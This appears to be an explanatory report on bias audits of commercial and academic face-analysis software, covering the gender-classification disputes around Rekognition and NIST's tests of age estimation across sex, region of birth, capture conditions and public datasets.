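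- The researchers had tested an outdated version, and Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018.
- They had not stated which confidence threshold they used, and results change with the threshold. Amazon recommended 99% for police work.
- Gender classification is facial analysis, a different feature from facial recognition, so it cannot be used to judge how well Rekognition matches faces.
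- Amazon's own test of the new version, on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, had found no significant difference in gender accuracy between the groups.

In her reply, summarised in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini pointed out that customers may keep using older versions after an update, and asked how many had moved to the new one. She argued that the software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, and that many users never change the default settings. For example, a spokesperson for an Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition to look for suspects said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later added that it treated matches only as leads. Buolamwini also objected that Amazon had not disclosed what its test photographs were or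 who was in them.

About two dozen researchers, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, supported her in an open letter in April 2019. According to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*, they rejected the claim that facial analysis and facial recognition use completely different technology. They argued that developers can train both on the same collections of faces, so bias in one is a reason to worry about the other.

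Both sides were partly right on this point. A 31% error rate for gender does not mean that Rekognition would match 31% of darker-skinned women to the wrong person, and the letter did not claim that it did. But the audit measured gender classification, which Amazon was selling, and its result for that feature in August 2018 is valid regardless of how accurately Rekognition matched faces.

Amazon's own test deserves more weight than its critics gave it. If the new version had still mislabelled 31% of African American women, the error rate for the whole African American group would have been above 15%, which would almost certainly have shown up in a test with 2,000 people in that group. So the software had improved, the photographs were easier, or the confidence threshold had removed the difficult faces, but outsiders could not tell which without the images and settings. A smaller gap could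 also have gone unnoticed, because skin colour varies widely within one ethnic category. Buolamwini and Gebru gave this as their reason for labelling skin type instead of ethnicity.

An independent test soon supported the claim of improvement. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues reported an October 2019 test of software from Amazon, Microsoft and the US company Clarifai. They used 20 photographs of each of 80 celebrities, with 20 celebrities in each combination of gender and skin type. Microsoft's software got the gender wrong in one of the 1,600 photographs and Amazon's in four. Clarifai's software, which no earlier audit had covered, got it wrong in 14% and was 19.1 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

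Celebrities are an easy test, though. Microsoft's product could also name the people in 98.7% of the pictures, so Microsoft had evidently trained some of its software on photographs of them. The 400 pictures in each group also show only 20 people, the same weakness as in FG-NET.

The companies had not made the same progress on age as on gender. Raji and colleagues counted an age estimate as correct if it was within eight years, and Microsoft was right for 74% of the pictures and Amazon for 58%. Both were least accurate on darker-skinned women, about 29 percentage points below their best group. Some of this gap may come from the labels, because the researchers calculated each person's age from the photograph's upload date, so people in pictures uploaded long after they were taken look younger than their labels. Even so, the contrast with gender is large, and Raji and colleagues suggest that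 public audits may push companies to fix only the task that the auditors tested.

### Withdrawn products and newer tests

Some companies stopped offering gender estimates. Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service in February 2020, saying that gender cannot be inferred from appearance. In June 2020, after protests against racism across the United States, IBM shut down its face analysis interface and left the market. Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law governed it, but neither commitment covered gender estimates for other customers. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop estimating gender, age, emotion, hair and make-up. It said such outputs could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of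 services.

As a result, nobody can repeat the 2017 test on current versions of the IBM and Microsoft products, and researchers now rely more on models they train or download themselves. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) trained identical small networks on UTKFace and on FairFace, another public collection, to provide baselines for comparison with a more balanced collection of their own. The table shows the share of people in each group whose gender each baseline model classified correctly.

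| Correct (%) | UTKFace model, women | UTKFace model, men | FairFace model, women | FairFace model, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 83.0 | 80.1 | 79.2 | 74.7 |
| Black | 55.0 | 92.5 | 65.0 | 75.8 |
| East Asian | 88.2 | 70.1 | 84.5 | 68.2 |
| Indian | 76.0 | 89.0 | 75.5 | 76.1 |
| Aged 60 to 69 | 68.0 | 93.5 | 57.9 | 88.4 |
| Aged 3 to 9 | 85.0 | 65.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 |

As in 2017, accuracy among women in these four racial groups was lowest for Black women. The models often labelled Black women and older women as men, but they also often labelled East Asian men and young boys as women. Among East Asian people, both models were 16 to 18 percentage points more accurate for women than for men. Averaging over all women and all men would partly cancel these opposite errors, just as averaging overestimates and underestimates of age does.

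The figures are weak evidence about products on sale. Bahiru and colleagues trained only the last layers of each network, and the resulting models were wrong for roughly a fifth of white people, a group on which the commercial products of 2017 made very few mistakes. The table also cannot show which of the two models is better, because the researchers split each collection into its own training and test portions, so the models were probably tested on different photographs.

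General-purpose models can answer questions about a person's gender as well as their age. The closest recent audit of such models, *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026), tested face matching rather than gender classification. The researchers showed nine openly available models pairs of photographs and asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that both showed the same person. The models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers dropped one because its scores were so uninformative.

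On IJB-C, a larger successor to the IJB-A test set, five of the remaining eight models made the most errors on white people. This differs from specialised face recognition, where groups with darker skin often fare worst, and suggests that gaps found in older gender classifiers may not carry over to this kind of model. Error rates varied even more between photo collections than between groups. The best model had an error rate of 5.1% on IJB-C and 29.5% on another collection, Racial Faces in the Wild. Öztürk and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of pictures per person, which averaged about 20 in IJB-C and fewer than four in Racial Faces in the Wild.

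They also found that some of the weakest models looked fair because they were almost equally bad for everyone. A gender classifier that guesses at random would have an error rate of 50% in every group, so it would show no gap between groups. Auditors therefore need to report each group's error rate as well as the differences between groups.

### The dispute over the label

An audit counts an error whenever the software's output differs from the label, but some critics consider the label the larger problem. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes reviewed research on automatic gender recognition and found that it almost always treated gender as binary, fixed for life and visible in the body. Very little of it took transgender people into account. On this view, treating appearance as proof of gender is a design flaw that equal error rates for light-skinned and dark-skinned people would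 not fix.

In 2019, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues ran commercial gender classifiers on portraits of Instagram users who had described their own gender in a hashtag. The labels matched the users' descriptions for about 98% of cisgender women and men, 87% of trans women and 70% of trans men. The classifiers were always wrong for people who described themselves as non-binary, agender or genderqueer, because the only available labels were "male" and "female", and more training data cannot reduce that error. People who tag their portraits this way may differ from other trans people, so the percentages are a rough guide to how often the software would misgender trans people in general.

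The harm a gender classifier does depends on how its output is used. Buolamwini's testimony cites work by Keyes and Scheuerman on cases ranging from advertisements that misgender people to doors that keep them out of public toilets. Raji and colleagues argue that even correct classifications can do harm, for instance by reinforcing stereotypes about how women and men should look. They warn that an audit that rewards companies for closing the accuracy gap between groups may help make gender classification itself seem acceptable.

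Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged in 2018 that two categories do not capture the complexity of gender or address transgender identities. They used two because the products did, and none of the three companies explained whether its software was meant to report sex or gender identity. They defended this by arguing that an auditor has to sort people into groups to find out whether a product treats darker-skinned women worse than lighter-skinned men, and that refusing to do so would have left an error rate of 35% undiscovered. Buolamwini later told Congress that testing software on different groups requires classification, done thoughtfully and with its limits acknowledged. She also warned that labelling faces by race and gender can take away people's ability to define themselves.

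Another argument for labels that record perceived gender is that much discrimination depends on how other people see a person, whatever that person's identity. For example, a researcher checking whether an image search for "engineer" shows mostly men needs to know what gender viewers will perceive, and usually cannot ask everyone in the pictures how they identify.

These positions are more compatible than they seem, because they concern different measurements. Perceived gender is a suitable label for studying how closely software agrees with human onlookers. Auditors can't use it to measure how often software misgenders people, because an onlooker and a classifier may make the same mistake about a trans man, and the audit will then count the classifier's answer as correct. Even with self-reported labels, errors on trans people would barely change the overall error rate, because trans people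 would be a small share of most test sets. Auditors have to report results for them separately, which requires enough people who are willing to be identified as trans in a collection of face photographs. Raji and colleagues describe this as a tension between representation and privacy, because including more people from a vulnerable group in a test set also exposes them to more risk.

Doubts about the labels do not undermine the main result of 2017. The annotators could consult each politician's name and title. Labeling errors could explain the gap only if the annotators had mislabeled about a fifth of the darker-skinned women and almost none of the lighter-skinned men.

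### Politicians' portraits as a narrow domain

Skin type corresponds closely to country in the parliamentary portraits. About 590 of the 681 people with lighter skin sat in the three Nordic parliaments, compared with about 19 of the 589 people with darker skin. European portraits also tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, while those from Rwanda and Senegal varied most in pose and lighting. Differences in the photographs could therefore explain part of any accuracy gap between lighter and darker faces in the whole set.

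Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether differences between the six countries' photographs explained the gap by looking at South Africa alone. It was the only country with a substantial number of both darker- and lighter-skinned people, and its photographs were the most consistent. The gap for darker-skinned women remained, with error rates of 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. No product mislabelled any lighter-skinned women, but there were only about 27 of them, so the result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. The researchers concluded that differences between the countries' photographs do not fully account for the gap, but they did not conclude that skin colour causes it. Darker skin may go together with face shapes, hairstyles or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, and separating these factors requires experiments that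 change one at a time.

The same figures suggest that error rates among men depended strongly on country. Microsoft's software mislabelled about 19 darker-skinned men, none of them among the 192 South Africans. Its error rate was therefore zero in South Africa and about 15% among the other 126 men, most of them from Senegal and Rwanda. IBM's error rate on darker-skinned men was 5.7% in South Africa and about 21% elsewhere. All the images were official portraits, and each product was tested on both groups in the same month, but pose and lighting could still explain the differences. So could skin tone within the merged category, since the Senegalese members had the darkest skin on average.

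These portraits are also much easier to classify than most pictures that customers would submit. The politicians faced the camera with neutral expressions or smiles. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on less controlled photographs, but a test on portraits can't show how much higher, or whether the increase would be the same for each group. The set also contains no children and no members of any Asian parliament, so it could not have revealed errors like those that Bahiru and colleagues' models made on young boys and East Asian men.

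## NIST's tests of age estimation on official photographs

NIST tests developers' age-estimation software on about 11.5 million photographs, far more than any audit uses. Government agencies took these photographs for their own purposes. Some people appear in both a well-lit office portrait and a border webcam picture, so NIST can compare the software's estimates for the same person under both conditions.

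The evaluation is free and open to developers anywhere, and it has no end date. Hanaoka and colleagues published results for six algorithms in May 2024, and by their update of 28 August 2025 they had tested 33 from 20 developers. The figures below come from that update and describe software submitted between September 2023 and July 2025. Vendors have since sent newer versions. A report card from NIST (2026) covers one that the Slovak firm Innovatrics submitted in May 2026.

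### Four collections and sealed software

| Collection | Photographs | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6,249,294 | 5,738,091 | US consulates in Mexico |
| Border | 2,715,230 | 632,520 | Webcams at US border desks |
| Mugshots | 1,482,667 | 1,482,667 | US police, after arrest |
| Office | 1,054,704 | 802,332 | US immigration offices |

Developers send NIST a compiled program, which NIST runs on its own machines. NIST does not release the photographs, so companies cannot tune their software to them, as they could have done with the parliamentary portraits. But NIST does not ask what data the developers trained on, so it cannot trace a gap between groups to its cause. The programs are also prototypes and may differ from the products on sale. NIST gives each program a label for the type of photograph, so a developer could make its software treat webcam pictures differently from portraits.

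The lowest mean absolute error (MAE) on the visa photographs, which NIST had also used in a 2014 test, fell from 4.3 years in that test to 2.6 in 2025. The best new algorithm, from the US firm Regula, came closer to the true age than the 2014 leader on only about two-thirds of the photographs.

An algorithm that estimates age well on one collection of photographs can do badly on another. For people aged 18 to 24, an algorithm from Brno University of Technology had a mean absolute error of 2.8 years on mugshots, 3.2 on border pictures and 3.7 on office portraits, but 10.5 on visa photographs. The larger error could come from the people, the pictures or both, because the visa applicants all applied in Mexico and some of their pictures are photographs of paper prints.

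### Country of birth instead of skin type

For the office and border photographs, NIST compares 12 groups, one for each combination of sex and six regions of birth. It uses region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. Hanaoka and colleagues give three reasons for not grouping people by Fitzpatrick skin type, the scale Buolamwini and Gebru used.

- Fitzpatrick types are not an accurate measure of pigmentation.
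- A dermatologist is supposed to determine the type by examining the person. A digital image is a poor substitute, because the colour of the light is usually unknown and the camera and screen settings also change how skin looks.
- Skin tone is only one of the facial features that a neural network can use. Cheekbones, jaws, noses, lips and eyelids also differ between populations.

NIST considers the third reason the most important and supports it with a result from face recognition. Many recognition algorithms wrongly match different people more often when those people were born in West Africa or China, two places whose populations have very different skin tones. Hanaoka and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of faces from these places in the training data.

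These are good reasons not to treat skin type as a summary of ethnicity. But some border pictures have underexposed faces, and without any measure of skin tone, NIST cannot check whether bad exposure harms age estimates more for darker faces than for lighter ones.

### Errors on office portraits

In the office portraits of people aged 18 to 30, 28 of the 33 algorithms had a higher MAE for women than for men. The difference was usually less than a year. Regula's algorithm, for instance, had an MAE of 2.6 years for women and 2.3 for men. The difference can be much larger at older ages. An algorithm from the Portuguese firm Youverse had an MAE of 3.7 years for women and 3.3 for men in the youngest band, but 12.3 and 9.7 for people aged 51 to 80.

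Accuracy differs by region of birth as well as by sex. In *FATE*, a conference talk on the evaluation, Hanaoka (2025) reported an MAE of 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe, the lowest of the 12 groups, and 3.3 years for women born in East Africa, the highest. Both figures are averages over ages 14 to 30 on office portraits. Hanaoka did not name the algorithm that produced them.

The gaps are wider in the false positive rate (FPR), because an age threshold magnifies differences between estimates. Under Challenge-25, 30 of the 33 algorithms had a higher FPR for girls aged 14 to 17 than for boys of the same age. The algorithm yoti-001, from the British firm Yoti, accepted 9.0% of the girls and 1.2% of the boys. Of the 12 groups compared at age 17, 25 algorithms had their highest FPR for women born in West Africa, and 25 had their lowest for men born in Eastern Europe.

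The exceptions are large enough to matter to a buyer. The table gives the FPR at age 17 for one algorithm that follows the usual pattern and two that do not.

| FPR at age 17 (%), Challenge-25 | Regula-000, women | Regula-000, men | Dermalog-002, women | Dermalog-002, men | Neurotechnology-001, women | Neurotechnology-001, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 7 | 0.3 | 11 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
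| West Africa | 9 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| South Asia | 3 | 0.7 | 26 | 9 | 13 | 20 |
| South-East Asia | 2 | 1.1 | 30 | 8 | 23 | 26 |
| East Asia | 1.3 | 0.2 | 29 | 5 | 26 | 37 |
| Eastern Europe | 2 | 0 | 31 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

Dermalog's software had its highest error rate on East European women, although the margin of error, about five percentage points, is too large to distinguish that rate from those for South-East Asian or East Asian women. Its error rate for African women was less than half as high. The software from the Lithuanian firm Neurotechnology did worst on East Asian men. A shop that chose between these products by overall error, or by assuming that error rates are always highest for African customers, could easily pick the wrong one for its customers.

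The pattern can also change between two versions from the same company. Neurotechnology's first submission, in October 2023, accepted 84% of 17-year-old West African men, 76% of East African men and 36% of East Asian men. Its second, nine months later, accepted 10%, 12% and 37%. The MAE for people aged 18 to 24 fell only from 3.7 to 3.2 years, so it barely reflected the large improvement for African men or the lack of improvement for East Asian men. Dermalog's update raised the acceptance rate for East Asian women from 14% to 29%.

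Hanaoka and colleagues expect patterns to differ between algorithms because each developer trains on its own collection of images, and different groups may be scarce in each collection. The results from the two Neurotechnology versions are consistent with that explanation, but NIST cannot test it without the training data. The reversal shows that West African men's faces carry enough information about age for a computer to use.

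Raising the challenge age for Yoti's software reduces the share of minors accepted but increases the share of adults asked for further proof. Under Challenge-28, yoti-001 accepted 3.2% of girls and 0.3% of boys aged 14 to 17. The difference between the girls' and boys' rates fell from 7.8 percentage points to 2.9, but the ratio rose from about 7 to about 11. If customers are spread evenly across ages 18 to 71, the share of adults asked for further proof rises from 8.2% to 13.7%.

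A small change to the threshold can affect results as much as the choice of model. Software from the French firm Unissey estimates age in whole years. It accepted 12.7% of girls when an estimate of 25 counted as a pass, and 7.4% when the estimate had to be above 25.

### When the Gini coefficient misleads

NIST summarises the spread of error rates across groups with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference in error rate between pairs of groups, divided by twice the mean rate. It reaches 1 if only one group has any errors. Dividing by the mean makes it a measure of relative inequality, so even a very accurate algorithm can score badly.

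The Gini depends on the mean rate as well as the differences between regions, as two algorithms' Challenge-25 rates for 17-year-old men from the six regions show. The algorithm idemia-002, from the French company Idemia, had rates between 0% and 3%, with a mean of about 0.8%. The average difference between two regions was 1.1 percentage points, and dividing by twice the mean gives a Gini of roughly 0.75. The algorithm hzailu-001, from a Chinese firm, had rates between 34% and 68%. The average difference was 16 points, but the mean was 53.5%, so the Gini was only 0.15.

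A buyer who chose the software with the lower Gini would get a product that accepts about half of all 17-year-old men, with a gap of 34 points between the best and worst regions. The largest gap with Idemia's software is 3 points. The same problem made the weakest models look fair in Öztürk and colleagues' face-matching tests.

When rates are near zero, the Gini coefficient also depends on very few people. Idemia's software accepted 3% of West African men, or about ten of the 316 in that group. If it had accepted half as many, the Gini would have fallen from 0.75 to about 0.6. NIST calculates its margins of error by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the people tested. If the software accepted none of those people, it accepts none in any new sample either, so the margin is zero, even though a result of zero among 316 people is compatible with a true rate of up to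 about 1%.

The Gini coefficient also does not show which groups an algorithm does badly on. Two algorithms could have the same score even if one does badly on the groups where the other does well, so the rates for each group are more useful to a buyer than the score.

### From the office to the border desk

The border webcam pictures measure 240 by 300 pixels, and the head may be turned, tilted or nodded by up to 45 degrees. Hanaoka and colleagues removed pictures in which face recognition software found a second face, usually someone standing behind the traveller, so the test set is somewhat cleaner than the cameras' raw output.

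The table compares false positive rates under Challenge-25 for people aged 14 to 17. The last two columns give the girls' rate minus the boys' rate, and the girls' rate divided by the boys' rate, first for the office and then for the border.

| Algorithm | Office, boys (%) | Office, girls (%) | Border, boys (%) | Border, girls (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incode-001 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 13.4 | 2.8 → 8.8 | 5.7 → 2.9 |
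| Nominder-000 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 2.1 → −0.1 | 2.1 → 1.0 |
| Neurotechnology-001 | 15.7 | 12.5 | 14.8 | 10.3 | −3.2 → −4.5 | 0.8 → 0.7 |
| Youverse-000 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 24.8 | 14.3 | 2.5 → −10.5 | 2.0 → 0.6 |

With the software from the US firm Incode, the rate was higher for girls than for boys in the office, and the gap widened at the border. Out of every 1,000 girls, the software would accept 100 more at the border than in the office, and out of every 1,000 boys, 40 more. The ratio between the two rates halved, because the rate for boys rose almost eightfold and the rate for girls fourfold, so a report that gave only the ratio would make the results look more equal at the border.

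Nominder's software had equal error rates for boys and girls on the border photographs because both rates were higher than on the office photographs, and the rate for boys rose more. An auditor who checked only for equal rates would prefer the border results, even though the software accepted nearly four times as many under-age boys there. Neurotechnology's algorithm made more errors on boys than on girls in both sets of photographs, and did slightly better on the border set. With Youverse's algorithm, the gap between boys and girls reversed at the border, and the error rate for boys was more than nine times the office rate.

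The same conflict between measures appears across the evaluation. The border rates were higher for both sexes with 26 of the 33 algorithms, lower for both with five, and higher for boys but lower for girls with two, both from the firm Ondato. The gap between the sexes was wider at the border with 21 algorithms when measured as a difference, but narrower with 25 when measured as the higher rate divided by the lower. Both were true for 15 algorithms, including Incode's, so whether poorer photographs widen or narrow the gap can depend on the measure used.

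Not every algorithm made many more errors on the border pictures. Idemia-002 accepted 0.2% of boys on the office portraits and 0.5% on the border pictures, and for girls the rates were 0.9% and 1.3%. Accurate estimates from a cheap webcam are therefore possible for most teenagers of both sexes, and a large rise in errors reflects the software as well as the camera.

An algorithm's MAE excludes pictures it fails to process, so the MAE can understate how much worse the algorithm performs on border photographs. Most algorithms returned an estimate for almost every border photograph, but one from the US firm Jumio failed on 4.3% of those showing people aged 18 to 24. Its MAE on the rest was 5.6 years, compared with 3.4 on office portraits.

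### The same people photographed twice

Hanaoka and colleagues say the office and border photographs show the same people, but they matched individuals only in a separate analysis, and they do not say that the false positive rates above come from matched pairs. The mix of ages could therefore differ between the two sets, and even a few years' difference in age can change the rate a great deal. In the office portraits, roc-000, an algorithm from the US firm ROC, accepted 2% of 14-year-olds and 10% of 17-year-olds. A border set with more 17-year-olds would have a higher false positive rate even if the cameras were identical.

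A difference in ages probably doesn't explain all of the change in Incode-001's rates. Even if everyone in the office portraits had been 17, with equal numbers from each region, the rates would have been about 1.7% for boys and 8.7% for girls, compared with 4.6% and 13.4% in the border photographs. For algorithms whose rates barely changed, such as Idemia's, a different mix of ages or regions could explain all of the change.

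The matched analysis avoids most of this problem. It includes only people aged 14 to 36 who had both kinds of photograph, taken at most two years apart. For each person, Hanaoka and colleagues subtracted the signed error on the office portrait from the signed error on the border picture, so that changes in true age cancel out. They reported the median difference for each sex and region.

They describe a positive change as a larger error at the border, but by their formula it means that the software judged the person older, relative to their true age, in the border picture than in the office one. If the software had underestimated someone's age in the office picture, a small positive change means that the border estimate was more accurate.

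| Median change (years) | Incode-001, women | Incode-001, men | Unissey-001, women | Unissey-001, men | Regula-000, women | Regula-000, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | +2.3 | +3.6 | −1.3 | −2.3 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| West Africa | +3.0 | +3.3 | −2.7 | −2.4 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| South Asia | +0.2 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −2.0 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| South-East Asia | −0.8 | +0.1 | −2.1 | −1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
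| East Asia | −1.0 | −0.1 | −2.3 | −2.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Eastern Europe | +2.4 | +2.9 | −2.8 | −2.2 | +0.8 | 0.0 |

The results for Incode's software are the clearest evidence in the evaluation that a change of capture conditions can affect groups differently. Between office and border photographs of the same people, the typical age estimate rose by 3.0 years for West African women and fell by 1.0 year for East Asian women, a relative shift of four years. In the office photographs, 17-year-old West African women already had a higher false positive rate than East Asian women of that age (16% compared with 7%), so a shift in this direction would widen that gap.

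The other two algorithms responded differently. Unissey's software lowered the typical estimate for men by 1.9 to 2.4 years in every region. This even shift hardly changes the gaps in years between groups of men, and an operator could correct most of it by adding about two years to each estimate. A fixed correction would not work for Incode's software, because the right amount depends on where the person was born. Regula's estimates changed by a year or less in nearly every group.

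With Incode's software, the changes were large among African people, almost as large among East European men and women, and very small among South Asian women. Poor exposure of dark skin cannot explain this pattern on its own. Hanaoka and colleagues have not yet related the errors to measurements of sharpness, exposure or head angle, so the cause is still unknown.

A median over ages 14 to 36 can also hide what happens to teenagers. With yoti-001, the median estimate for women was lower at the border than in the office in five of the six regions, but the false positive rate among girls aged 14 to 17 rose from 9.0% in the office to 19.6% at the border. Both results would be explained if border estimates were pulled more strongly towards the mean age, which would raise them for teenagers and lower them for people in their thirties. Differences between the samples could also have contributed,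 because only the medians come from matched people.

### Glasses, head angle and resolution

Many border pictures show people wearing glasses, but the office portraits do not, so glasses are one part of the change in capture conditions. To measure their effect, Hanaoka and colleagues used 16,677 pairs of border pictures from 9,181 people aged 14 to 36, each pair showing the same person with and without glasses. They identified the glasses with software rather than by eye.

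Glasses affected the algorithms differently. Dermalog-001 and Incode-000 overestimated the ages of both sexes more when people wore glasses, and yoti-001 did so only for women. Roc-000 overestimated more when people took their glasses off. Neurotechnology-000 and Unissey-001 greatly underestimated the ages of people who wore glasses. A shop that asks customers to remove their glasses could therefore reduce errors with some products, but would increase errors with roc-000. Hanaoka and colleagues did not break the results down by region of birth.

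For head yaw, NIST filmed 29 people as they turned their heads to each side, reaching between 30 and 60 degrees. An algorithm estimated the person's age separately in each frame, and the researchers compared the result with the average from the frames in which that person faced forwards. They then fitted a line:

size of the change in estimated age = u × sin(yaw)

The value u is the expected change in estimated age at a yaw of 90 degrees, although no head turned that far. If u is 4 years, the expected change is 2 years at 30 degrees and 2.8 years at 45. NIST publishes u for each algorithm on its website. The formula ignores the sign of the change, so u does not show whether turning the head raises or lowers the age estimate. Only higher estimates would let more teenagers through an age check. Twenty-nine people are also too few to compare groups by sex and region.

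Resolution is harder to isolate because the visa photographs and border pictures also differ in lighting, pose and population. The distance between the eyes averages 69 pixels in the visa photographs and 38 in the border pictures. Hanaoka and colleagues wrote that they lacked the resources for an exhaustive study of blur, exposure and resolution. The 2026 report card from NIST treats resolution as a separate topic. In the 2025 talk, Hanaoka listed lower-quality photographs among the subjects that still needed work.

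### Selfies, second tries and make-up

Officials take all the photographs in the four main collections, whereas people using an online age check photograph themselves and choose the light, distance and angle. A selfie may be much sharper than a border picture but is less controlled than an office portrait, so the error on selfies won't necessarily fall between the errors on those two types of photograph. The only selfies in the evaluation are 1,991 pictures of one man, the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself almost daily since 2000.

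Kalina's pictures show how much estimates can vary for the same face. He uses nearly the same pose every time, yet his estimated age changed by an average of about one to three years from one day to the next, depending on the algorithm. Estimates also varied within a one-minute video of Patrick Grother, one of the NIST researchers, even while he sat almost still, and they varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned.

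The test allows one estimate per photograph, whereas a teenager at home may be able to try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five will succeed. Real attempts are not independent, because part of the error is specific to the person. Most algorithms overestimated Kalina's age year after year, often by about five years. Some teenagers would therefore pass on nearly every attempt and others on almost none, and the share who pass at least once in five attempts would be between 5% and 23%.

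Hanaoka and colleagues also exclude disguises, cosmetics and attempts to fool the camera with a picture or mask. Even make-up worn without intent to deceive could affect the comparison between the sexes. Nobody recorded who wore it in the office portraits, but if girls wore more than boys and it raised the software's estimates of their age, it could account for part of their higher false positive rate.

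The population is also unusual, because the regional comparison covers immigrants and travellers from 34 countries, none of them in Latin America. It leaves out people born in the United States, the United Kingdom and France, who make up most of the customers in those countries. Children under 14 appear only in the Mexican visa photographs. In 2025, Hanaoka announced plans for a new worldwide collection covering ages from birth to 99 and over, and another of high-resolution pictures of people aged 14 to 99.

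## Age and gender models tested on photo collections they were not trained on

NIST does not release its photographs, so most academic research on age and gender estimation relies on a few public collections of faces. Researchers can train a model on one collection and test it on another, which imitates what happens when a customer's photographs differ from the developer's. Errors nearly always increase in these tests, but it is much harder to find out why they increase, or for which groups of people.

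### The main public collections

| Collection | People | Pictures | How age and group were recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH | Over 13,000 people aged 16 to 77, mostly Black men | 55,134 police mugshots | Legal age, and sex from official identity documents |
| IMDB-WIKI | Celebrities | About 500,000 pictures from the film site IMDb and Wikipedia | Noisy automatic labels, which two research teams later cleaned |
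| AgeDB | 440 celebrities aged 3 to 101 | About 16,500 varied pictures | Year of the photograph minus year of birth |
| UTKFace | People of all ages | About 24,000, from the web and older collections | Age estimated by a model and checked by people; gender and race from appearance |
| FairFace | Seven racial groups in similar numbers | 108,501, mostly from the photo site Flickr | Online workers' judgement of age band, gender and race |
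| Casual Conversations 1 | 3,011 paid adults in five US cities | 45,186 videos of about a minute | Age and gender from the participants; skin type from annotators |
| Casual Conversations 2 | 5,567 people in seven countries | 26,467 videos | Age and gender from the participants; skin type from annotators |

Most of these collections come from one kind of source, which determines who is in the pictures and how they were taken. Police photographs show people who were arrested, facing the camera against a plain background. MORPH, one such collection, has 36,832 images of Black men and 13 of Asian women, according to *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images*. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) point out in *FairFace* that politicians in celebrity collections may be older than most people and actors more attractive, and that professionals usually take their pictures.

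Kärkkäinen and Joo built FairFace to cover a wider range of people. They began with 7,125 random faces from a huge set of Flickr pictures, estimated the racial mix in each country, and adjusted how many pictures they drew from each. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped sampling from the United States and Europe. Three online workers labeled each face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo kept a label if at least two workers agreed on it. They then trained a model on these labels and rechecked by hand the images where its predictions differed from the workers' labels.

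The age labels differ in meaning between collections. AgeDB subtracts the year of birth from the year of the photo, so two people born a day apart, on 31 December and 1 January, get ages that differ by a year. The ages in AFAD, the mainly Asian collection, come from a social network that required users to be at least 15 but did not check their ages. A model called DEX made the first estimate of each age in UTKFace, so a test on UTKFace partly measures agreement with DEX. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) describes all of UTKFace's labels as apparent, meaning that the people in the pictures were not asked for the information.

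Casual Conversations avoids this problem because participants gave their own age and gender. But *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) notes that self-reported collections are expensive to make and that their images tend to be much cleaner than everyday photographs.

### How error rises on an unfamiliar collection

Earlier papers on age estimation seldom tested models on a second collection, and many overstated accuracy on the one they used. Most papers that used MORPH had the same people in the training and test photographs, so a model could do well by recognising them. Published errors on MORPH fell for a decade, and researchers credited new training objectives designed for age. Paplhám and Franc retrained eight methods under identical conditions, keeping each person's photographs in only one part of the data. All eight had a mean absolute error between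 2.78 and 2.83 years. They attribute the apparent progress to overlapping identities or to developers tuning their models on the test set.

They then tested each model on the other collections. The table shows the MAE in years for one standard network, which they first trained on IMDB-WIKI and then on the collection named in the row.

| Trained on | Tested on AgeDB | Tested on AFAD | Tested on MORPH | Tested on UTKFace |
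|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgeDB | 5.81 | 7.83 | 4.83 | 8.45 |
| AFAD | 15.70 | 3.14 | 6.80 | 12.10 |
| MORPH | 9.66 | 6.69 | 2.81 | 8.97 |
| UTKFace | 6.61 | 5.51 | 5.09 | 4.38 |

Within each column, the photographs are of the same kind, and the model trained on that collection had the lowest error. On AgeDB, the error of the model trained on AFAD was 2.7 times that of the model trained on AgeDB. Comparisons along a row are less informative because some collections are harder than others. For example, the AgeDB model was more accurate on MORPH than on AgeDB, probably because mugshots of adults are easier than varied pictures of people aged 3 to 101.

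Some of these tests may also not be fully independent of the training data. Kärkkäinen and Joo list MORPH among the sources of UTKFace, so the UTKFace model may have trained on people who appear in the MORPH test. Every model in the table was also trained on IMDB-WIKI, and some of the celebrities in it may appear in AgeDB.

Without pretraining, the network trained on AgeDB had an MAE of 7.65 years on AgeDB and 14.70 on AFAD, which it had not been trained on. Pretraining on IMDB-WIKI reduced the error much more on AFAD, by 6.9 years compared with 1.8 on AgeDB.

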